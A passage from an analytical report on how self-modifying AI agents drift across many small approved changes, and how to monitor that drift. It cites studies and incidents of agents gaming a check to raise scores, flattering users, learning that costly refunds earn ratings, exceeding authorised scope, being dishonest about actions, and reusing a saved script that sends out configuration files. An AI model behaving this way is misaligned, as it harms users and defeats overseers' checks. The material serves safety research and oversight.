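where d(ℓ) is the distance between z(ℓ, t₀) and z(ℓ, t₁), α(ℓ) is the importance of that layer for safety, and the sum runs over all five layers. Overseers see only part of the system's full state x, perhaps its instruction files, logs and some of its behaviour. If O(x) stands for that part, the drift they can observe is

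D_obs(t₀, t₁) = the distance between O(x(t₀)) and O(x(t₁)).

Control weakens when an agent's drift (D) grows much faster than the drift its overseer can see (D_obs). For example, an agent might change its self-description, store memories under the new description for a month, and then restore the old one. An overseer who looks only at the self-description sees no drift, even though the memories from that month remain.

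Even a log that measured the size of each step perfectly would not show how far the system had drifted in total. If the distances behave like ordinary ones, the total drift can be anywhere between zero and the sum of the individual drifts, depending on whether the steps cancel or line up.

The formula is far from usable as a measuring tool. It needs a measure of distance between two sets of weights or memories that reflects how differently the agent will act, and Tallam doesn't supply one. D also rises when the system improves, so a large value doesn't by itself indicate harm.

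In Tallam's governance-load score, weight updates ranked first at 0.90 and memory second at 0.61. That order is fragile because the inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them. If the observability of weight updates were 0.25 instead of 0.15, their score would drop to 0.60, just below memory's.

The low score for self-description is better supported, because people can read and restore a text file. For an agent that edits only its self-description and memory, memory accounts for 0.61 of the combined score of 0.63. Yet its log might consist mostly of edits to the self-description, since those are easy to record. Tallam adds that close monitoring of the readable layers can push change into the others if they offer an easier way to the same result. This is plausible, though Tallam is arguing by analogy with other measures that lose their value once they become targets.

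### Tests and logs that change too

A log that shows every revision passing its tests is reassuring only if the tests still check the same things. Suppose one test requires the server agent to ask before deleting any file. Users complain about having to confirm the deletion of temporary files, so a revision exempts the temporary folder and adjusts the test to match. A later revision starts saving users' exports in that folder. The agent can now delete a user's work without asking, and it still passes every test.

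Changing tests along with the code is normal and often good practice, because a new feature needs new tests and a repaired fault needs a test to catch it if it returns. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), a coding agent revised its own strategies over 725 rounds, and 493 of the 527 commits that changed strategy code also changed tests. Nothing suggests that these edits weakened the tests. But passing in round 700 meant passing a different set of tests than in round 10, so a chart of pass rates over the whole period would mean very little.

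A change to the logging can have the same effect. If the agent makes 200 unconfirmed deletions a month and a revision stops recording those under 10 megabytes to save space, the recorded number might fall to 80. The agent would then look much more cautious on a dashboard.

Neither example involves an attempt to deceive. But when a system can influence the check that decides which versions survive, selection favours versions that pass the check, however they do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a case in which an agent raised its score by interfering with a check instead of solving the problem the check was meant to detect.

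### How a fixed test wears out

Keeping the test unchanged avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose 16 versions of a system would all score 80% in the long run, and each takes a test of 100 cases. The standard error of each score is 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 87% on average, by luck. If a process keeps that version and its score, the log records a gain of about 7 points even though the system has not improved.

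Hu and Tang measured this effect by testing the surviving versions on separate questions that were not used to select them. When the reused test had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scores on a larger test become inflated more slowly as it is reused, but a laboratory that makes thousands of changes also reuses the test much more.

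Apart from luck, this can also happen when a system sees which questions it failed and adapts to those questions specifically. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), where agents rewrote a harness for understanding videos, the gap between the reused test and fresh questions was 2.0 points when the agents couldn't see the questions and 3.2 when they received the richest feedback. Agents that saw text records of earlier attempts quoted test questions in their code about one and a half times as often as expected by chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the same 20 examples were used both to suggest changes and to judge them. The gain on those examples reached 24 points, while the gain on a separate test diverged from it.

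A test can also become too easy. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) compared agents selected on a fixed set of 76 mathematics problems with agents selected on problems that grew harder. On separate problems, the two best agents from the fixed set solved 32.0% and 26.6%, and the best agent from the other group solved 45.1%. Once the fixed-set agents had mastered a stable part of their test, their code kept changing, but the scores gave little guidance about which changes to keep. The comparison somewhat favours the harder problems, because 45.1% was the highest of several results and the fixed set had only two.

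Feng, Pennello and colleagues note in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) that collecting new data for every modification may be impractical when most modifications are minor or follow each other quickly. So the faster a company ships modifications, the more often it has to reuse the same test.

Testing each change on fresh questions wouldn't fix everything. Hu and Tang show that if every proposed change is slightly harmful and the test is too small to detect the harm, a rule that keeps whatever scores better will slowly make the system worse, even though every accepted change records a gain. Suppose, using the server agent's numbers, that 40 proposals each lower the true score by half a point and the measured difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. About 15 of them will look like improvements and be accepted. Their recorded gains will total roughly 17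 points, but the true score will have fallen by 7.5.

Most of a system's proposed changes could plausibly be harmful. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after the first rewrite of a very short instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. These were fairly small models changing brief instructions, so the share of improvements may be higher for a strong model that edits a large program. Anyone who plotted the system's actual scores on fresh questions over time would notice the decline, which adding up the gains in the log would not reveal.

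### Approvals that outlive their reasons

Suppose a reviewer lets the server agent delete old log files without confirmation because the company backs up its disks every night. The approval log records the change, the passing tests, the reviewer's name and the word "approved". Six months later, another team stops the backups to save money. The agent's code hasn't changed, but the reason for approving the change no longer holds, and the other team has no record that the approval depended on the backups.

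An approval can also lapse when the system itself hasn't changed, because it is a judgement about a change under certain conditions, such as who uses the agent, what it can reach and which other safeguards exist. If the log entry omits those conditions, nobody can search the log for lapsed approvals. Even an entry that gives a reason, such as "Low risk, files are temporary", may not mention the backups that made the change acceptable.

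Agents do something similar when they learn from experience. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can turn an experience that was correct in one situation into a general rule that is harmful elsewhere. The agent stores the lesson in memory without the circumstances. The survey recommends recording each operation's safety properties, authority and future influence together. That would help with the agent's own changes, but someone would still have to connect the record to a decision made by another department.

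Tests, too, are valid only under certain conditions. Akhtyamov simulated a credit-screening system after a regulator had changed how it interpreted a rule. The gate tested proposed updates on stored cases. As long as those cases kept the answers that were correct under the old interpretation, the gate rejected every update, because it counted correct adaptations as new mistakes. The simulation used a simple program in place of a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on which is used. An agent that followed the old interpretation perfectly would also continue to pass, and that error is harder to notice.

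### Whether version control already solves the problem

An engineer might reply that version control keeps every revision, so anyone who wants to know how much the system has changed can compare the original with the current version.

The history is worth keeping because the comparison would be impossible without it. But the server agent's history could contain all 21 versions and every line that changed between them and still not include the 85% figure. To get that figure, somebody has to run both versions on the same kind of test. This would take only 800 test runs for the server agent, but a process built around individual changes doesn't make anyone responsible for requesting them.

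The history may also be less complete than it looks. Akhtyamov distinguishes between auditing a change and being able to reproduce the behaviour. In his simulation, all 540 logs, containing 43,814 records, passed a check that no record had been removed or reordered. An agent that relies on another company's model could still behave differently with the same harness, because the provider may have updated the model, a tool may return different data, or the agent's memory may have grown. A company that runs last year's code with this year's model and memory is testing a combination that never existed. The distinction may also matter in law, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behavioural drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

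Engineers can find the decline without finding a change to undo. They often locate a fault by testing the version halfway through the history, then repeating this on the half where the fault appeared until one change remains. This works when a single change caused the fault. In the server agent's case, the tenth version confirms 90% of destructive actions, so each half of the history accounts for 5 points. The next split leaves differences of 2.5 points, which are too small to detect reliably with 400 cases. All 20 changes contributed equally, and each has a valid approval in the log.

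## Evidence of accumulated change in agents and products

The server agent is an invented example, but researchers have looked for similar changes in working agents. Most of their experiments compare an agent before and after a period of learning, which can show that its behaviour changed but usually not how much each update contributed. For products, the best evidence comes from two companies' explanations of their own mistakes.

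### Restoring an agent's description but not its memory

Tallam tested whether undoing an edit to an agent's readable self-description also undoes the change in its behaviour. The original description told the agent to be careful and thorough, ask clarifying questions and admit what it didn't know. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with as few caveats as possible.

Tallam gave the agent a memory by having it respond to users who wanted speed. One said the team hated long analysis, and another asked the agent to remember that momentum mattered more than completeness. The agent decided which exchanges to store. It then gave advice on five problems where haste could cause harm, such as whether to rush out a security patch that might break a large customer's system. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and the larger gpt-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

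| Condition | Edited manner | Tendency to act | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

"Edited manner" is the judge's rating of how strongly an answer showed the concise, decisive style. The share of the shift that survived the restoration is

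(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The same calculation gives a share of 65% for the tendency to act and 94% for the loss of thoroughness. With only five tasks, a one-point difference on a single answer moves an average by 0.2. The restored agent scored only 3.6 out of 7 for following its own self-description, while the control scored 7.0.

Tallam didn't expose an agent with the original description to the same impatient users. Such an agent might have stored similar memories and become just as hasty, so the result doesn't prove that the edit itself had a lasting effect. The memories were also largely requests to be quick, so an agent that acts on them is arguably doing what its users want. Still, the result suggests that an operator who restores the text file but leaves the memory alone may not get the old behaviour back.

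### The follow-up with two more models

In April 2026, Tallam repeated the four conditions with gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered ten tasks three times in each condition, for a total of 240 responses. This time Tallam measured how much each answer differed from the control's answer to the same task, instead of having a model judge the answers. The first measure was the number of character edits needed to turn one answer into the other. The second compared the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

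| Condition | gpt-4o-mini: embedding distance | gpt-4o-mini: average length | Haiku 4.5: embedding distance | Haiku 4.5: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 1,580 characters | 0 | 1,726 characters |
| Edited, no memory | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

For each task, Tallam divided the restored agent's distance from the control by the distance between the edited agent with memory and the control. Measured with embeddings, the average ratio was 0.78 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.80 for Haiku. With character edits, the ratios were 0.92 and 0.95. Two days before the run, Tallam had set a pass mark that required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.30 for both models. Both passed easily on either measure. The character-edit measure is less reliable because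 it depends so much on the length of the answers. An answer of 575 characters must differ from one of 1,580 by at least 64%, however similar their content.

Tallam admits that the follow-up can't distinguish a lasting change from a change of context. Adding any text to a prompt may alter the answer, and the restored agent's prompt contained 50 memory items that the control's did not. Distance also doesn't show the direction of a change, so the restored agent's answers could be as far from the control's as the edited agent's were without resembling the edited agent's.

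A more serious problem with the design is that nothing that happened under the edited description could enter the memory. The 50 items were general technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, and they were the same in every run. An agent that had never been edited but held the same items would have received the same prompt as the restored one. The follow-up therefore shows that unrelated text in memory changes the answers of two small models, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the effects of an old self-description persist.

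Tallam plans a study of 2,700 responses with two more conditions. One restores the description and clears the memory, and the other replaces the memory with irrelevant text of the same length. The second condition should be more informative. As Tallam points out, the companies' models keep nothing between calls, so an agent with its original description and an empty memory receives exactly the same prompt as the control. To test whether the edit itself persists, the study would also need memories that agents formed with and without the edit.

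### Safety lost while learning ordinary tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the fixed sequence of steps it follows to handle a task), and measured safety mainly by giving agents harmful requests before and after the changes.

| What changed | Harmful coding requests | Before | After |
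|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of fixing software bugs | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of improvement on coding tasks | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The agent with memory used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. Its weights didn't change, but it had summarised strategies from its earlier work on SWE-bench and received those summaries with each request. Refusals fell by 45 points, but successful harm rose by only 20 points, so in many cases the agent tried to comply and failed.

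The workflow result is more relevant to human review. The improved workflow asked a model for three independent solutions and then combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. A person who read the new workflow line by line would have had little reason to object, because combining several solutions is a common way to raise accuracy. However, the original workflow already carried out more than half of the harmful requests.

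Agents also created unsafe tools. In 25 test cases, each of eight models first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. The model then used the tool in a second job where a security flaw mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second jobs were unsafe. This is weaker evidence of accumulated change than the memory result, because an agent that wrote new code for the second job might have made the same mistakes.

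A service agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. When Shao and colleagues gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of past actions and customer ratings, the models often chose what had earned high ratings over what the customer or the business needed. Without the records, they never did this in the tests. The researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand to bring out the problem, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in ordinary use.

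In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With a memory fixed in advance, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

They also controlled for context length, which Tallam's follow-up did not. They took the stored experience out of the prompt and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out when its memory kept growing as it worked.

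| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone explains at most a small part of the rise. The likely reason is that experience from completed tasks shows how to get things done but includes few examples of stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more entries at once made a GPT-4o agent less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

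Some of this lost safety had come from the agent's incompetence. In some of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that the agent had mainly learned from its memory to write its output in the required format. It hadn't become more willing to do harm, but its attempts now worked. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, but only 9% on browser tasks. The distinction matters mainly to reviewers, who may wrongly treat the original agent's failures as evidence of good judgement.

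Storing examples of refusals kept harmful behaviour down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A team would call the examples a success if it measured only safety, but would remove them if it measured only completed tasks.

### Tests with newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were small or already old when the results appeared. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Tallam chose lightweight models to save money. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

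The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In the first part of each sequence, the agent receives ordinary requests and feedback, and may change its instruction files, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it tasks that it can complete safely, but in which the habits it has learned might cause harm. A copy that never changed itself attempts the same tasks.

The agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged copies did so in none. The unchanged copies scored zero because a search program had rewritten the tasks to find ones on which only the changed agent behaved unsafely. The result proves that such failures exist, but is weak evidence of how common they are.

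Across every version of a task tried in the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242, so learning sometimes prevented a failure. This broader count is a fairer comparison, but it is still biased against the changed agents because the search targeted their weaknesses.

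Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, changes to instruction files in 38.8% and changes to memory in 37.1%. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. The instruction files usually failed because a rule that suited one task became a general rule. In Tallam's scheme, these files are far easier to govern than memory, yet they caused about as many failures here. The two findings are compatible because a file that is easy to read is easier to govern only if someone reads it, and no one reviewed these changes.

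Das and colleagues let each agent change only one of the three parts, so their results don't show how changes to different parts combine. They also compared each changed agent with one that had made no changes, so they can't attribute a failure to a particular edit.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly isolates how harm persists. Its agents saved procedures from past work as "skills". After every task, the researchers deleted the files, conversation and running programs but kept the skills, so only the skills could carry harm from one task to the next.

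In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the team's code. The agent installs the same script, though that person said nothing about sending files.

One study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on 525 tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session that contained only harmless requests. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased the harm done on malicious tasks in 17.

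This evidence concerns what happens when an attacker has gone but the skill remains. It doesn't show that agents go wrong through ordinary work, because an attacker wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the evidence is narrower than the number of combinations suggests.

### How the decline develops over time

It is tempting to extrapolate from a small loss per update. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance in each generation would remove about 40% after 50 generations, since

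0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant rate that nobody has measured. The few experiments that followed agents over time found different patterns. When Shao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmful behaviour mostly rose early and then stayed high, although it worsened further in the longest runs, which lasted about 800 steps.

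The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. It stayed stable until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single case with ten test questions. Because one remembered event caused most of the decline, someone who examined the log closely might have found it.

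*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) defines intent drift as a series of updates that shifts an agent's priorities away from its intended goals or limits. It cautions that the observations it cites don't by themselves establish drift across updates, and the same caution applies to most of these experiments. They give good evidence that learning can make an agent less safe, but only a few tracked the change from one update to the next, and none followed a commercial agent for months.

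### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Companies have more experience with long series of updates, but they rarely publish what went wrong. One exception is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it typically tested many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

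The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and complaints that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before and was researching related subjects, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

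The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague unease, and it went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The results were probably weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the new training signal also came from thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to reward answers that agree with them, that bias would have affected both the training and the test meant to check it.

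OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and reported no results for models trained with individual changes left out. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both explanations could be right. But if the thumbs-up signal caused most of the flattery, the problem was mainly one bad change and only partly an interaction between harmless ones.

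The case also doesn't fit well with the claim that companies fail because they review only individual changes, since OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. The evaluation failed because no test covered the changed behaviour and because the testers who sensed a difference couldn't express it as a score. Even testing the whole system only catches the kinds of change that someone has thought to measure or will take seriously without a measurement.

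OpenAI also wrongly expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes included too little about what was new. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. That is an overstatement for a product with frequent updates, but OpenAI could clearly predict little about how users would experience the adjustments from their number and size.

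### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
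| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster resumption of old sessions | A bug removed earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers from Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy | Coding quality fell |

Each change got through for a different reason. Anthropic's tests had shown that the new reasoning setting slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, which Anthropic thought was a good trade. Users could choose the old setting, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, and a stricter check of the code would not have prevented that.

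The bug passed the reviews and tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and because two unrelated experiments obscured it. One affected how the system queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. According to InfoQ, internal use also failed to catch the bug because staff ran different builds from the public one.

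The tests were too narrow to detect the drop in quality from the word limits. Anthropic says the instruction hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say which ones. This is the clearest sign in the account that changes interacted. Even so, Anthropic considered the problem fixed after removing that one line.

The case offers limited evidence about joint effects because the three changes were never all in effect at once. The lower reasoning setting and the bug overlapped for about 12 days, and the word limits took effect only after Anthropic had reversed both. The three therefore can't have combined in the software to produce one large fault. But different users had different problems at different times, so their complaints together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish the reports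 from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

All three changes aimed to save time or computing costs, and each reduced how much the model reasoned, remembered of its reasoning, or wrote. A reviewer could defend each change separately, but nobody appears to have asked how much reasoning the product had lost in total since February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the higher setting. Asking might have led the company to take the common theme in the complaints more seriously, though it probably would not have exposed the bug.

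Stella Laurenzo, who was outside Anthropic, compared Claude Code's behaviour over time. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and published the results on GitHub. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, and her files may not represent typical users. But the problems she reported fit the changes that Anthropic later identified, and she found them in records of what the agent did, without access to Anthropic's change log.

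Neither case involved a model rewriting itself without control. OpenAI's staff chose the training changes and approved the release. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether Claude wrote any of the three changes to Claude Code, and describes them as the company's decisions. The cases are evidence about review at well-funded companies with strong reasons to keep their customers. In both, users noticed the change in behaviour before the company's own checks identified it. OpenAI had a single release to reverse and began within four days. Anthropic had to separate the effects of three changes made on different schedules, and nearly seven weeks passed between the first change and the last repair.

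## Methods for reviewing accumulated change

A company has to test the whole system, not only the latest change, to notice accumulated change before users do. It can also limit how much the system may change between tests, and prepare to restore an earlier version if a test goes badly.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

The most direct method is to keep the approved baseline and run it alongside the current version at set intervals. When a company approves a version as a whole, it saves everything that affects the system's behaviour, including the instruction files, the memory, the tools, and the weights or the exact version of a provider's model. Each month, for example, it gives both versions the same test cases in the same week, so that a change in an outside database affects both. It compares the scores, and someone reads a sample of the cases where the two versions acted differently.

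Reviewers read answers from the older and newer versions side by side to catch changes that no test measures, such as ChatGPT's flattery. They may notice that one answer agrees with everything the user says. Hiding which answer is newer helps, because a reader who expects an improvement is likely to find one.

Comparing two versions of an agent like the one whose rate of asking for confirmation fell from 95% to 85% takes 800 runs, with 400 cases per version. At three minutes each, the runs take 40 hours on one machine or two hours on 20. Reading 50 pairs of answers at six minutes a pair takes a person five hours. These figures are invented, but a comparison on this scale would fit easily into a working week.

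The method misses damage that happens between two comparisons. If a provider retires the old model, the company can no longer run its baseline and has only the saved answers. Someone also has to decide when to replace the baseline, because constantly updating it or never updating it can hide a decline. Comparing with several approved versions avoids both of these problems but multiplies the number of runs.

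A comparison with an earlier version stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest about which actions it had taken. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so the decline was large enough to show between one version and the next. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor would be much less useful for detecting a slow decline.

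### Adding up small shortfalls

If a company judges each comparison separately, it can miss a small but lasting drop every time. With 400 cases per version, a fall from 95% to 93% could easily be chance, because the threshold for a single test is about 3.3 points. Factories have the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and they have long dealt with it by adding up the shortfalls on a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart.

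Let d_t be the shortfall at reading t, which is the baseline score minus the current score in percentage points. The running sum starts at zero and follows

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The allowance k is a shortfall small enough to ignore, and h determines how much evidence the company wants before it acts.

If the score drops by 2 points and stays there, with k = 1, h = 5 and no noise, each reading adds 1 to the sum. The sum reaches 5 at the fifth reading and exceeds it at the sixth, which sets off the alarm. If each revision instead lowered the score by another half point, as in the server agent's decline, the alarm would go off at the seventh reading.

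| Lasting drop | Alarm with k = 1, h = 5 | Alarm with k = 1, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or less | Never | Never |
| 2 points | 6th reading | 11th reading |
| 3 points | 3rd reading | 6th reading |
| 6 points | 2nd reading | 3rd reading |

The formula resets any negative sum to zero so that a good period can't hide a later decline. Without this rule, ten readings of 1 point above the baseline would bring the sum to −20, and a 2-point drop would then have to last 26 readings to set off the alarm.

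If each reading uses 400 newly drawn cases, it will typically be off by about 1.1 points. A 2-point drop would still set off the alarm after about six readings on average, while an unchanged system would set it off only once in several thousand readings. These figures hold only if the company knows the baseline score precisely. If it measured the baseline on 400 cases too, the baseline would look more than a point better than it is roughly one time in six, and the sum would then tend to climb even though nothing had changed. Measuring the baseline once on 10,000 cases reduces its error to about 0.2 points.

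A running sum requires no meetings and delays no work until its alarm goes off. But with weekly readings, a 2-point drop takes six weeks to set off the alarm. Daily readings cut that to six days but need seven times as many cases. The alarm also doesn't show which revision caused the drop, and several may have contributed. A company that tracks 50 measures needs 50 sums, which together produce more false alarms than one would. It will still miss changes in anything it doesn't track.

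### A gate that restricts what may change

Both methods find a decline after it has happened. A company can also restrict the changes that a system can make to itself. Akhtyamov's simulated gate does this for a lender's screening system. The system flags a case if, for example, the name of a company's owner matches one on an official list and that owner holds a large enough stake. Partway through each run, a regulator reinterprets the rule, the system starts to flag too many cases, and it proposes repairs to itself.

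It may edit only its harness, here its instructions, the way it calls tools, and its choice among a library of ready-made checks. The gate tests each proposed edit on stored cases. Let n be the number of cases in which the targeted error could occur, b the number that the edit repairs and c the number that it breaks. The estimated improvement and its standard error are

g = (b − c) / n,

SE = √[ (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ ].

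The gate admits an edit only if g − 1.96·SE is greater than zero and the edit spoils no more than 0.5% of the answers that the current version gets right. Akhtyamov allowed that small loss because the simulated system makes random slips, so a rule against any loss would reject almost every edit. Akhtyamov withheld half of the stored cases from the gate and used them afterwards to check its decisions. Before an edit goes live, the gate records the test result in a tamper-evident log.

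In one run, the system proposed to stop treating official listings as a reason to flag anyone. The edit removed 287 false alarms among 4,561 cases and added 4, a clear improvement of 6.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.7. The gate rejected the edit because it also made 864 of the 6,696 previously correct answers (12.9%) wrong.

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased the errors on the hidden cases. Akhtyamov then tried a weaker rule, which admitted any edit that reduced the number of visible errors in the latest batch. Of the 550 edits it admitted, 309 did harm. Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so wrongly cleared cases usually go unseen. The system could therefore look better by flagging fewer cases. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should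 have flagged. In one group of ten runs, it missed 79.7% on average, although its false alarm rate was as low as that of a perfectly updated system.

The contrast between the two rules is better evidence than the zero. As Akhtyamov points out, the hidden cases come from the same stream as the visible ones and have the same labels, so an edit that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other. The edits also came from a random search through a short list that contained the right answer, whereas a language model writing free text could propose stranger edits.

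The gate can also be too strict. In the hardest group of runs, it rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times and left five of the ten runs unrepaired. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% repaired all ten without admitting a harmful edit. Whether the gate saves time depends on the alternative, which Akhtyamov assumed was an engineer installing the right repair 2,000 cases after the regulator's change. In the three groups of medium difficulty, the self-repairing system made 82 to 236 more errors than a perfectly updated one, compared with 293 to 455 more under the engineer. In the hardest group, the engineer's approach led to fewer extra errors, 408 compared with 500.

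This gate, used alone, has the same weakness as other checks on single changes, because it compares each edit with the version in use. If every edit used its full 0.5% tolerance, four edits could make about 2% of the originally correct answers wrong, and 20 could make about 10% wrong. No run in the simulation admitted more than four edits, but a busy agent might admit 20 in a week. Periodically comparing the current version with the approved baseline would reveal the accumulated loss.

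Akhtyamov also admits that the gate can't detect some drift, because it protects only what the company measures. The simulated cases contain no protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, so an edit that treated one group worse could pass. To deal with a provider's changes to the model, Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model's version and settings constant where possible, recording what the tools return, and regularly running the same set of prompts to see whether the answers change.

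### Auditing the rules that pile up

The harness in that simulation never grew beyond about 250 characters. Working agents collect far more text, and some of it goes out of date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked a personal collection of notes and scripts that three AI tools edited every day. The policy was to turn any mistake that might recur into a written rule or an automatic check. In 41 days, the rule text tripled from 4,921 words to 15,122, even though a clear-out on day 20 removed about a third of it. Limiting the length of the main rule file didn't reduce the total, because rules moved into other files.

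Once a month, a read-only AI agent searched the files for statements that were no longer true. To test this audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 errors in a copy of the collection that already had 47 known stale statements, then measured recall by running the audit three times on each of three Claude models.

| Model | Average recall, 47 stale statements | Average recall, 20 planted errors |
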